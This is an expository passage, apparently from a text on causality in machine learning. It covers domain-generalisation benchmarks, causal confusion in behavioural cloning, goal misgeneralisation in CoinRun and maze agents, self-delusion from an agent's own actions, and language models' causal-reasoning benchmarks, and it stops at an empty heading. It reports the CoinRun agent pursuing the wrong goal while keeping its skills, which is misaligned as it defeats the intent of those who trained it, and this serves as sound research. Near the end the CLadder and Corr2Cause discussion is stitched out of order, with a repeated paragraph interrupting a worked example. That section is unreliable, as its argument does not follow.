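In practice the benefit has been hard to find. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) with IRM and seven other methods on seven image datasets. In each test they held out one domain, trained on the rest, and measured accuracy on the held-out domain. They trained 45,900 networks in total. The table gives their results for ordinary training, IRM and CORAL. CORAL, which trains networks to produce features with similar statistics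 in every domain, had the best average accuracy.

| Method | Average over seven datasets | Coloured MNIST | Coloured MNIST, with settings chosen on the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

Whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings, no method beat the average for ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

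Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, tinted so that the link between colour and the right answer differs across domains. Of the seven datasets, it is the closest to the problem IRM is meant to solve. IRM did much better on it, but only when its settings were chosen using data from the hidden domain, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept as a fair test. So IRM can find the stable feature, but results on the training domains didn't reliably show which version had found it.

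Ordinary training also had some help, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images for all the datasets except the two made from MNIST digits. They think of this as removing features, since a network can't rely on a colour that keeps changing. Randomising the colours is also a crude intervention, made by someone who already believes that colour doesn't determine what the object is.

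### Predictors that use only causes

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea more directly. They used medical and social research to pick out the causes themselves instead of leaving that to an algorithm. Their 16 prediction tasks covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and each had data from more than one domain.

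One task was to predict whether someone has a diabetes diagnosis, with racial groups as the domains. The records have 25 features. Nastl and Hardt were confident that four of them are causes: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. They counted another 13 as arguably causal, such as obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but can also be affected by it. Six more, including high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

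In all 16 tasks, models with access to every feature had the best accuracy, within error bars, in both familiar and new domains. In seven tasks, models restricted to the clear causes did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone. The drop in accuracy from familiar to new domains was also significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. It was smaller with only the clear causes in just one task, hospital mortality, where the model again just predicted the most common answer.

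In all five tasks that had features caused by the target, adding those features to the target's causes improved accuracy in new domains. Nastl and Hardt also tried IRM and four other causal methods on the eight tasks with enough domains, and none beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search for causes rarely returned any, and one named the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

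The researchers may have misidentified some causes, so they trained 468,000 more models to check whether the result depended on their choice. They removed causes one at a time, added other features one at a time, and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. The only exceptions to the result came from the task of predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Models for that task did better in new domains without the feature for the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause of a correct answer.

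Nastl and Hardt don't think this refutes the theory. In theory, a model based on all the direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case error when everything except the mechanism behind the target can change by any amount. This doesn't guarantee that the model will do best under ordinary changes, and it requires every direct cause to be in the data. They also suggest why models that use all features might predict better. If two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same recorded features have the same chance of the outcome in both, then the best prediction for each kind of person is also the same in both. High blood pressure is then a useful sign of diabetes in every group, and a model that ignores it loses useful information.

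### How large a change has to be

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the causal features in the study did not behave like causes. For three tasks where the causal models had done especially badly, they examined how much the relation between each feature and the target changed across domains. It changed the most for many of the features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income-prediction task, and barely changed for many of the non-causal ones. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that there were hidden confounders.

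This is a fair criticism of the study as a test of the theory, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use causal features. If two researchers who consult the literature feature by feature can't find a set whose relation to the target stays the same, others will probably struggle too.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which causal features do win. The target is

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

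where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and the noise has variance 1. In training s = 1. If s is still 1 in use, a model with all the features does best, and if s has become −1, a model with only x does best. (In the formula r contributes to y exactly as x does, so calling it non-causal is a matter of labelling. The important thing is that its contribution changes.)

We can work out where the advantage switches. Let r be a single feature with variance 1, independent of x, with b = 1 and plenty of training data. The average squared errors are:

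| s in use | Model with x and r | Model with x only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

Dropping r helps only once it has lost more than half of its original effect. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in their own simulations, where causal features performed better only after a strong shift. A spurious correlation can therefore weaken a good deal and still be worth using.

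### An imitator that waits for its own brake light

The models in those studies only made predictions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) examines agents that act on their predictions. The agents learned by behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict an expert's actions from what the expert could see, then has the network act in place of the expert.

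Their main example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. To see what goes wrong, imagine a video with ten frames a second, in which an obstacle stays in view for five seconds of every minute. The driver brakes on 50 frames out of 600, and the light follows one frame behind. Now take a network that brakes exactly when the light is on:

1. In training it is wrong on two frames a minute, the first with the obstacle and the first without it. It is right on the other 598, or 99.7%.
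2. It does equally well on new recordings of the same driver, because the light follows the driver's foot there too.
3. Then the network drives. The light is off at the start, so it doesn't brake. Since it doesn't brake, the light stays off, and it hits the first obstacle.

Braking turns on the light, but the network has learned to brake in response to the light. While the expert drove, the light was correlated with obstacles because the expert braked for them. When the network drives, its own actions control the light, and that correlation disappears. Changing the driver is enough to cause this distribution shift, even if the road stays the same.

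A driving network that can't see the dashboard has to watch the road, and it drives better than one that sees both. De Haan and colleagues reproduced this harm from extra information in several standard tasks by showing agents their own previous action, for instance as a number in the corner of the screen in the video game Pong. These agents needed far more demonstrations to match agents that weren't shown their previous action, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than the other agents but scored lower when they played.

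Another group found the same thing without a planted clue, using a simulated car in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network given the car's past positions predicted the expert's driving better than one without them. But the network without them drove nearly twice as far and had about half as many collisions, 3.4 against 6.5.

De Haan and colleagues propose solving this problem with experiments. They train one network that can work from any subset of its inputs, which gives 2ⁿ candidate policies for n inputs. Then they either run candidates in the environment and compare the rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the candidates disagree. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that needs only recorded demonstrations. It works without experiments only because the researchers supplied the causal knowledge themselves,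 by assuming from the start that the misleading input is the previous action.

The correct rule in the driving example is "brake when there is an obstacle", which is as simple as any rule in Brooks's robots. So causal confusion is good evidence that an agent must respond to the right variable, but much weaker evidence that it needs a causal model of the road.

### The coin at the end of the level

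In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin on the way.

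This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The mistake is causal, because touching the coin caused the reward and reaching the end was only correlated with it.

The agent's mistake fits what varied in training. The layout of obstacles and monsters changed from level to level, so the agent learned to handle new layouts. The coin's position never changed, so the agent could not have learned from any amount of practice whether the reward was for reaching the coin or the wall behind it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them everywhere.

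An agent may not need reward in the new levels either. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning after the coin had moved and pursued the coin, although it had no information about reward in those levels.

A little variation isn't always enough, however. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to control a mouse in a maze game, where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training, within larger and larger regions around the corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

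### Does more data cure causal confusion?

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, began with a small version of the brake-light problem. A network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on in the previous step, and three inputs of random noise. They measure how causal its policy is by

c = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on)

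A network that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second scores log 9 ≈ 2.2. One that is equally likely to brake in both cases scores zero, and one that follows the light scores less than zero. The perfect policy has an infinite score.

Deeper networks learned to follow the obstacle faster. A network with no hidden layers made no progress, even though it could represent the correct rule.

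Training can solve this problem because the data include moments when the obstacle has just appeared and the light is still off. In the driving example, two frames in every 600 were informative in this way. More data bring more such frames, and a network that keeps reducing its errors must eventually get them right. The original CoinRun levels contain no comparable cases because the coin is always at the end, so adding more levels of that kind would not have helped. Including a few levels with the coin elsewhere did help.

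Yue and colleagues then trained networks to play more than 40 video games by imitating people. Of their over 8,300 hours of human play, they used about 7,000 hours (500 million frames) to compare networks with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Each network takes the screen and the player's past actions as input. Since people tend to keep pressing the same key, a network could mostly repeat the last action and ignore the screen.

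To measure this, they replace some frames at random with frames from other scenes in the same game, leave the record of actions alone, and see how much the network's predictions change:

score = Σ KL( f(o, a), f(õ, a) )

Here o is the original sequence of frames, õ is the altered one, a is the sequence of actions, and f gives the network's probabilities for the next action. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they are identical. The sum runs over many stretches of play. The score generally rose with network size and the amount of data, except at the smallest amount, 30 million frames.

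This is encouraging, but the score shows only that a network depends on the screen, not that it depends on the right things there. A network that braked for a brake light on the screen would also get a high score. The score even kept rising after the networks had begun to overfit, getting better on the training data and worse on new data. The large experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the network with 600 million parameters has only 9 layers and the one with 300 million has 20.

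In one maze in the shooting game *Quake*, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. Yue and colleagues found that the largest network pressed all three in only about 20% of trials, but in about 80% when it also received the instruction to press the red button. People often press a button in passing while they turn, so a network that skips it still looks almost exactly like a good player. The mistake matters only later, when the door stays locked, and imitation training doesn't penalise that failure.

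### What divides the two sides

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between predicting and acting. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, nobody acts on the predictions. A model that identifies people with diabetes by their high blood pressure could be useless for deciding how to prevent the disease.

Nastl and Hardt say that people who favour causal methods should now produce real datasets on which those methods win, and they suggest two places to look. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. In a well-known set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors gave them more intensive care. The correlation reliably predicts who will survive in that hospital, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely stay at home would send home some of the patients in most danger.

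The answer also depends on whether situations missing from the training data matter for the task. If one in a hundred cow photos is taken on a beach, a classifier that relies on grass loses at most about one percentage point of accuracy on cows, which most users wouldn't notice, but a car that fails to brake one time in a hundred is a disaster. Training for average accuracy creates little pressure to remove either error, because it counts them equally.

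Correlations are probably enough for a system that sorts photographs or forecasts sales, provided developers collect broader data and retrain the system whenever conditions change. The benchmark results support this. The approach is less convincing for agents that are supposed to do things nobody has done before. Their actions create new conditions, as the imitating driver's did, and there may be no records of those conditions until the agent has acted.

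## Can causes be learned from recorded data alone?

A large language model gets most of its training by learning to predict the next word in a fixed collection of text, which is empirical risk minimisation on a huge scale. Developers then use the model as an agent in situations that the text may not cover. Acting well in those situations may require causal knowledge, which the causal hierarchy theorem implies can't be learned from pure observation without extra assumptions. But unlike a record of shorts and ice creams, text also describes people's experiments and explanations.

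### Adding a gloomier town

Pessimists argue that scaling, which means training ever larger models on ever more data, won't cure causal confusion when something important is missing from the records. Suppose the cousin of the man in shorts, who has the same habits, moves to a town where only 10% of days are sunny, so P(Z=1) = 0.1. Out of 1,000 days, he wears shorts on 80 of the 100 sunny ones and 180 of the 900 dull ones. He buys an ice cream on 48 of those sunny days and 18 of those dull days, so

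P(Y=1 | X=1) = (48 + 18) / (80 + 180) ≈ 0.25

For the man, who has sun on half of all days, the figure was 0.50, so no single number is right for both towns. A model trained on equally many days from each town, without labels for the town, will estimate 0.42. That would be right for a town with sun on 30% of days, but it is wrong for both towns in the data. Adding another million days in the same proportions would not change the estimate.

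If every record names the town, the model can learn 0.50 for one town and 0.25 for the other. This corrects the forecasts but not the decision about giving away shorts. The cousin buys ice cream on 25% of his days in shorts and 11% of his days in trousers, so shorts still seem to increase ice cream sales, but a giveaway would leave him at his usual 15%.

The pessimists expect hidden conditions like the weather to be common in any large dataset. They also expect a model trained to predict to make mistakes when it has to act, as the imitating driver did. They accept that the problem is a matter of degree and later training may remove some of the bad correlations.

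### What a larger model could work out

One reply is that a large model can infer which town its data comes from without being told. Suppose it has a record of the man's clothes for the previous 30 days, and he wore shorts on 15 of them. That record is about 50 times as likely in the sunny town, where he wears shorts on half of days, as in the gloomy one, where he wears them on 26%. The model's forecast for the next day in shorts then moves from 0.42 to almost exactly 0.50. Language models have plenty of clues like this, because a document's style and subject are good evidence of where it came from. This answers the worry about forecasts, provided the clues are there.

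Knowing which town the data came from doesn't reveal that the weather affects both how many people wear shorts and how much ice cream they buy. Optimists reply that a neural network can invent variables nobody recorded, and that one also trained on sunscreen sales might infer a hidden factor behind all three. They point to Gregor Mendel, who worked out that peas inherit discrete factors long before anyone could see a gene. Pessimists answer that a model trained on fixed data can form such a hypothesis but can't test it, whereas Mendel could test his by choosing which plants to cross.

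Another reply relies on compression. A model that has to describe a lot of data compactly should drop shallow correlations in favour of the true structure, which explains more with a shorter description. The two towns allow a rough test. Describing how shorts and ice cream go together takes three numbers per town. An account based on the sun takes one number per town, for how often it shines, plus four shared by all towns, for the rates of shorts and ice cream on sunny and dull days.

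| Data | Correlations only | Hidden sun |
|---|---|---|
| All towns mixed together | 3 numbers | 5 numbers |
| Two towns, told apart | 6 | 6 |
| Ten towns, told apart | 30 | 14 |

So compression favours including the sun only if the model can tell at least three towns apart. When the records are mixed together, it favours leaving the sun out. Even with ten towns, a more complicated explanation in which shorts do affect sales could fit the data equally well, and its complexity would be the only reason to reject it.

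A model might also learn both things and still use shorts in its forecasts, despite having learned about the sun. Its forecast for the giveaway depends on which of the two it uses.

### Records that contain experiments

The most promising reply is that text contains more than observational data. Scientific papers report trials, programmers describe what happened when they changed a line of code, and textbooks explain why correlation isn't causation. People also learn most of their science from accounts like these, without running controlled trials themselves.

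The pessimists grant that a model trained on all this will learn to talk about causes, and that doing so takes some causal reasoning. They are less sure that the model will apply what it has learned. It might explain well why wearing shorts doesn't make people buy ice cream, yet still recommend giving away shorts to raise ice cream sales. They add that children start by dropping things and testing their parents' limits, while a language model can't run such experiments during its training on text. But dropping a spoon teaches a child some simple physics and very little about confounders, which adults routinely misjudge until somebody teaches them.

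How much experimenting do the records have to contain? Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, varied the amount directly. The difficulty in such recordings is that the agents' intentions get mixed up with the workings of the environment. For example, a model of traffic might learn to accelerate because the next car moves off, when the real reason is that the light has turned green. Ghosh therefore made the recorded experts act partly at random:

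P(action | state) = (1 − σ) × expert's policy + σ × random choice

When σ = 0, the expert never deviates, and the data can't separate intentions from physics. In three coordination tasks with two to four agents, errors in the recovered causal graph fell steadily as σ rose. Errors in predicting the outcomes of unfamiliar policies also fell, by up to a factor of about 100 for adversarial policies. The example of the man in shorts shows why. If a flatmate chose his clothes by tossing a coin on half of all days, the gap in ice-cream buying between shorts and trousers would shrink from 0.30 to 0.15, and if the flatmate did this every day, the gap would vanish.

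Ghosh also compared 1,240 trained models and found that those with better causal graphs made better predictions, but this link was confounded because more randomness in the data improved both. The link disappeared among models trained with the same level of randomness. Given the same data, a model without any graph predicted just as well. The graph helped mainly when agents saw only part of the environment or faced a new layout, and using a wrong graph was worse than using none. So most of the benefit came from having experiments in the data, and a learner could get that benefit without an explicit causal model.

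### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

People rarely act at random, however. They act on what they know, which recordings often leave out. Suppose one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told where the prize was, learns that whichever box is opened contains the prize. This prediction is always correct as long as the expert chooses the box.

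Now the model has to choose without any information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability 0.5. If it picks box 1, it then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true probability is still 0.5. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a delusion. The model treats its own action as evidence of where the prize is, because in training the action always came from someone who knew. The network that waited for its own brake light made a similar mistake, in effect treating its failure to brake as evidence that the road was clear.

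The correction is to treat one's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. The two ways of updating are:

- After watching an expert: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- After acting oneself: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) represents the evidence that an expert's choice provides about the hidden fact. It must be removed when the choice is one's own, because that choice provides no such evidence.

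A model that treats its own choices as an expert's can become more confident in a choice after it fails. Ortega and colleagues give an example with five slot machines, each equally likely at first to be the best. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats that choice as the expert's, it multiplies the chance that the expert would play machine 3 by the chance of losing on it. This gives 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 if machine 3 is the best, and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for each of the other four possibilities. The probability that machine 3 is best rises from 1/5 to 1/3. The correct calculation leaves out the 0.6 and the 0.1, because the expert didn't make the choice, and the probability falls to 1/13.

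Each losing play makes the model more confident in the machine it is losing on. In one of the three published sample runs of this kind, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. It also settled on a bad machine in another of the three. When the model treated past actions as interventions, it ended up playing mostly machine 1 in all three runs.

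A language model acts by writing text. If it writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu, that sentence enters the conversation as if someone who had read the menu had written it, and the model may then produce more text that supports it. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the rest of the conversation reveals the hidden facts, and large when it doesn't. Adding a model's own text to the next training set would reinforce its mistakes.

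The proposed remedy is called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do, then takes its own action, and the situation develops from there. The expert then reveals what the right action would have been, and training adjusts the model's prediction towards it. Since the expert's knowledge no longer determines what the model does, the model learns to draw conclusions only from the results of its actions.

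This requires an expert to be available during training. Ortega and colleagues considered the problem unsolved for a learner that has only recordings. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what happens next. A recording in which someone opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was probably in a different box that day. More recordings don't help either, because the expert knew where the prize was in all of them. The learner needs some assumption about what the expert knew.

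### Learning to experiment by watching

The situation is different if the recorded expert starts out knowing as little as the learner. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn how to experiment from recordings of experiments, then make discoveries of its own.

Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode. The agent has five steps to set variables and watch what happens to the others. It then finds out which variable it must maximize and chooses an intervention. The agent learned only by imitating recordings of an expert that sets each variable once and uses the results to pick the best intervention.

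In the 1,277 graph structures used for training, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test graphs, D was either the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from that influence to E. The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward. It also matched the expert's choices much better than simple rules like repeating whatever had worked best so far or following the strongest correlation. So it had learned a way to find out about causes that it could use on a link it had never seen in training.

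This worked only because the agent could experiment during the test. Agents that Lampinen and colleagues allowed only to watch the variables, in both training and the test, did far worse. The agents also needed variety in training. Those trained on 428 graph structures handled new links less well, and those trained on 195 did poorly. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on just those five, even when the combination was new to it.

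Delusions aren't a problem here, because the agent can find out everything the expert knows. The expert goes through the variables in a fixed order from a random starting point, and its final choice depends on results that the agent can also see. An expert that knew the graph in advance could have skipped the experiments, and its imitators would have learned to skip them and guess. Both kinds of expert write text on the internet. Someone describing how they tracked down a bug shows each test and its result, while someone writing a manual already knows the answer.

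Lampinen and colleagues then gave a similar task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In each game, the player earns a reward for choosing the object that is unique in one feature (colour, shape or texture), and has to discover which feature counts. The player can experiment by changing one feature of an object, choosing that object and seeing whether it earns a reward. The prompt contained four example games, in which only two of the three features counted. Chinchilla could then succeed in games where the third feature counted, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

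The researchers helped the model a little by choosing the best of ten prompts, though they based that choice on the familiar features. The model was also sensitive to what the examples showed. Its performance dropped drastically when texture was the new feature and the example player stopped experimenting as soon as it had found the answer. Texture came last in the order of experiments, so the player in those examples never tested it.

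Explanations could even resolve ambiguities in the training data. In another task, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the reward could have been for any of them, just as it was ambiguous when the coin always lay at the end of the level. When the unique colour, shape and texture later belonged to different objects, agents that had also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape chose by shape, and those with explanations about texture chose by texture. This is some evidence against the worry that models won't act on what they read, although each explanation came right alongside the event it explained, which is rare in ordinary text.

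Lampinen and colleagues see these results as a partial answer to Pearl. They point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. But they don't think passive learning is as good as active learning, and their causal graphs were small, had no loops and allowed only a few kinds of experiment.

### Learning from the results of one's own actions

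The optimists' last reply is that training can continue after a model goes into use. The pessimists answer that if the model keeps learning to predict new records in the same way, it may replace its old spurious correlations with new ones. It may also learn too slowly if its own actions change conditions suddenly, and some mistakes can't be undone. They have more hope for training that rewards a model for the results of its actions. For them, the biggest open question is whether a modest amount of this training can override what the model learned from text.

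Reinforcement learning can produce causal strategies from scratch in a small environment. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network with a memory on a wide variety of causal graphs. This is meta-learning, in which a system practises on many problems until it has learned how to learn about a new one. The network received rewards but no instruction in causal inference.

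Each graph had five variables, one of which was always hidden and could act as a confounder. The agent had four steps to gather information. In the quiz that followed, the environment set one of the visible variables to −5, and the agent chose the variable it expected to be highest. Its reward was that variable's value. Choosing at random earns −1.25 on average, and just avoiding the variable set to −5 earns about zero. Dasgupta and colleagues froze the network after training and tested it on 408 graphs unlike any it had practised on.

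They compared agents with access to different kinds of information:

| What the agent could do before the quiz | It did better than | When it did better |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a variable and see a case in which it happened to equal 5 | The best possible player who uses only correlations | The quiz variable had causes of its own |
| Set a variable to 5 | The agent in the row above | A hidden confounder affected the quiz variable |
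| Set a variable to 5, then say what would have happened in that same case under a different intervention | The agent in the row above | Chance variation decided which variable was highest |

These are the situations in which each extra kind of causal reasoning should help, so the results are more convincing than a higher average score would be. On average, agents that set variables had only a marginal advantage over agents that observed them (p = 0.06), but the advantage was clear when there was a hidden confounder (p = 0.00001). Agents that chose their own experiments did better than agents whose experiments were random.

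The first row needs some caution. A variable without causes varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a value of 5 would be 50 standard deviations out, and no real record would contain one. Agents that saw only ordinary cases did worse. All the graphs also had the same simple form, with effects that just add up, so the agents had practised on problems very similar to those in the test.

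### Language models that run experiments

Current language models combine the two kinds of training. They first learn from text, and developers then train many of them further by reinforcement learning and give them tools. One common method rewards a model only for answers that a program can check. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with training on worked answers, using models of 3 to 32 billion parameters that had to calculate probabilities from a given causal graph. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better on new questions, including harder ones, but only for some combinations of model size and training question. The training helped models that already reasoned fairly well make fewer mistakes. Because the questions supplied the graph, the results are evidence about how well models use causal knowledge,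 but not about how they would acquire it.

Finding the graph is harder. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gave language models a limited number of interventions on an artificial system and scored the arrows they proposed. The score combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Classical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions | 42.7% |
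| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% |
| Random graph | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% |

The language models proposed too many arrows, while the classical algorithm proposed fewer and was right more often. Giving the models statistical tools often made them decline to answer instead of running more useful experiments. Deb and colleagues regard these results as a test of the benchmark more than of the models, partly because random graphs score so well on it. Stronger models have come out since.

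*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) tests such agents on variables stripped of meaning, so that they can't rely on what they have read about the subject, and makes them decide which experiments to run and when to stop. Of the agents' mistakes, 94.5% came from the design of the experiments and the rest from drawing the wrong conclusions. Chinchilla's task was easier to plan, since its examples laid out a fixed series of experiments to copy. On this benchmark, basic statistical tools did help a lot, across several families of models, while advanced tools added little for models that lacked the simpler skills.

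If models are weak at choosing experiments, developers could train them to do it. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) trains a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for this task. The model receives a causal graph, a measure of how poorly each mechanism is understood, and a summary of recent experiments. It then proposes four interventions, such as setting the variable X₂ to 1.3. The reason to start from a language model is that its training text includes a lot about causes, so it should make better guesses about the effects of an intervention than a network trained from scratch. But that text contains nothing about this particular X₂, so the model's guesses about it can draw only on how causes behave in general.

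## How well language models answer causal questions

Any current language model will answer that smoking causes cancer, but countless documents in its training data state this, so the answer reveals little about whether it can reason about causes. In 2023 researchers disagreed over how much of the models' apparent skill was recall of training text. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported high scores on several causal tasks, and some readers took GPT-4's lead over smaller models as a sign that causal reasoning emerges as models get larger.

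### The causal parrots dispute

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, replied that language models repeat causal facts they have found in text. For example, a scientist can learn that air gets colder with altitude by measuring temperature and altitude at many places and working out which affects the other, while a language model can get this fact from Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues argue that only the scientist's route counts as understanding. A model that learns by reading will also pick up false statements, which would explain why the models of the time got some causal questions right and others wrong.

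Learning about causes from text avoids the limit described by the causal hierarchy theorem, under which observations alone almost never determine the effects of interventions. For a system that observes text, the sentence "the sun sells ice cream, and shorts don't" is an observation, but it also contains the answer to whether an intervention, getting people to wear shorts, would sell more ice cream.

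Zečević and colleagues illustrate this with the correlation between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has per head, which presumably arises because both depend on wealth. The national records alone can't show whether getting people to eat more chocolate would win a country more prizes, but someone who has also read that wealth explains both knows that it wouldn't.

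They conjecture that a model gives the right causal answer only if the answer was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error. They concede that proving this would require tracing the facts in the training data, which is barely feasible, so they instead tested how often models answered correctly. They asked 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, and 36 about everyday physics.

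| Model | Causal chains | Everyday physics |
|---|---|---|
| OPT (Meta) | 20% | 19% |
| Luminous (Aleph Alpha) | 50% | 11% |
| GPT-3 | 45% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 92% |

GPT-4 doesn't seem to be just repeating facts from its training data here. Zečević and colleagues point out that an earlier version of their paper was public before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the model may have seen the questions. But GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions in a set about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and it is hard to see how it could have done that by repeating stored facts. Following a chain of causes is easy logic, though, and very different from working out what causes what.

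### Questions with the facts removed

Zhijing Jin and colleagues built two tests to separate reasoning from recall. The questions in Corr2Cause, which Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, introduced, use letters instead of things. Each question lists which variables correlate and then makes a causal claim, and the model must decide whether the claim follows. A simple item in this format would be:

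- There are three variables and no hidden ones. A correlates with C, and B correlates with C, but A is independent of B. Does A directly cause C?

The answer is yes. If C caused A or B, then A and B would be correlated through C, so the graph must be A → C ← B. Suppose instead that A and B are correlated but become independent once we know C. The claim no longer follows, because C could cause both, just as sunny weather leads people to wear shorts and eat ice cream.

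The full test has 207,972 items with up to six variables, and the claim follows in fewer than a fifth of them. A model could get most answers right by always answering no. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's yes answers that are correct with the share of valid claims it labels yes. GPT-4 scored 29.1, compared with 20.4 for random answers. The best of the 17 models, a small one called BART, scored only 33.4.

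Training on the questions raised the score of one small model, RoBERTa, to 94.7, but much of what it learned was about the wording. Its score fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims, and to 67.9 when they replaced the letters A, B and C with Z, Y and X.

A later experiment suggests that the untrained models lacked a method, but could follow enough of one to benefit when researchers supplied it. The PC algorithm, a standard procedure for this kind of problem, starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes the link between any two that are independent, or that become independent given other variables. It then finds where two arrows must point into the same variable, and uses those arrows to work out the direction of others where it can. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues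 (2024) led models through the algorithm with one question per step. All five models they tried did better, and the improvement held when the variable names and wording were changed.

Jin's other test, CLadder, has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. As *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) explains, a program calculates each answer from a causal graph and then turns the problem into an everyday story. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) notes that a model has to do two things, extract the causal information from the story and then apply causal inference to it. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, print an item that runs roughly as follows:

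- Of the patients not assigned a drug treatment, 30% have freckles, and 18% take all their assigned drugs. Of those assigned the treatment, 29% have freckles, and 59% take all their assigned drugs. Does taking all the assigned drugs increase the chance of freckles?

If the assignment affects freckles only through the drugs people take, the usual estimate divides the change in freckles by the change in drug-taking:

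(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) ≈ −0.02

In 2023, language models did not reliably answer the causal questions in CLadder, a benchmark by Jin and colleagues. GPT-4 got 62% right and Meta's first LLaMA model got 44%, while random guessing would get 50%. Jin and colleagues also wrote a prompt, CausalCoT, with instructions to identify the causal graph and the type of question before calculating.

Anyone who thinks that drugs don't cause freckles can answer this item without doing the division. When variables have familiar names, a correct answer may therefore come from recall rather than reasoning. Other items could lead a model that reasons well to give answers that are marked wrong. In one, 48% of the patients not assigned a drug have a sister, compared with 8% of those assigned it, and the question is whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. A careful reader might object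 that no treatment affects whether people have sisters. The answers in Corr2Cause assume that variables are never independent by coincidence, for instance because two effects exactly cancel out, but its question template doesn't mention this. A model that allowed for such coincidences would reject claims that the benchmark counts as valid, and so lose marks.

### Changing the names

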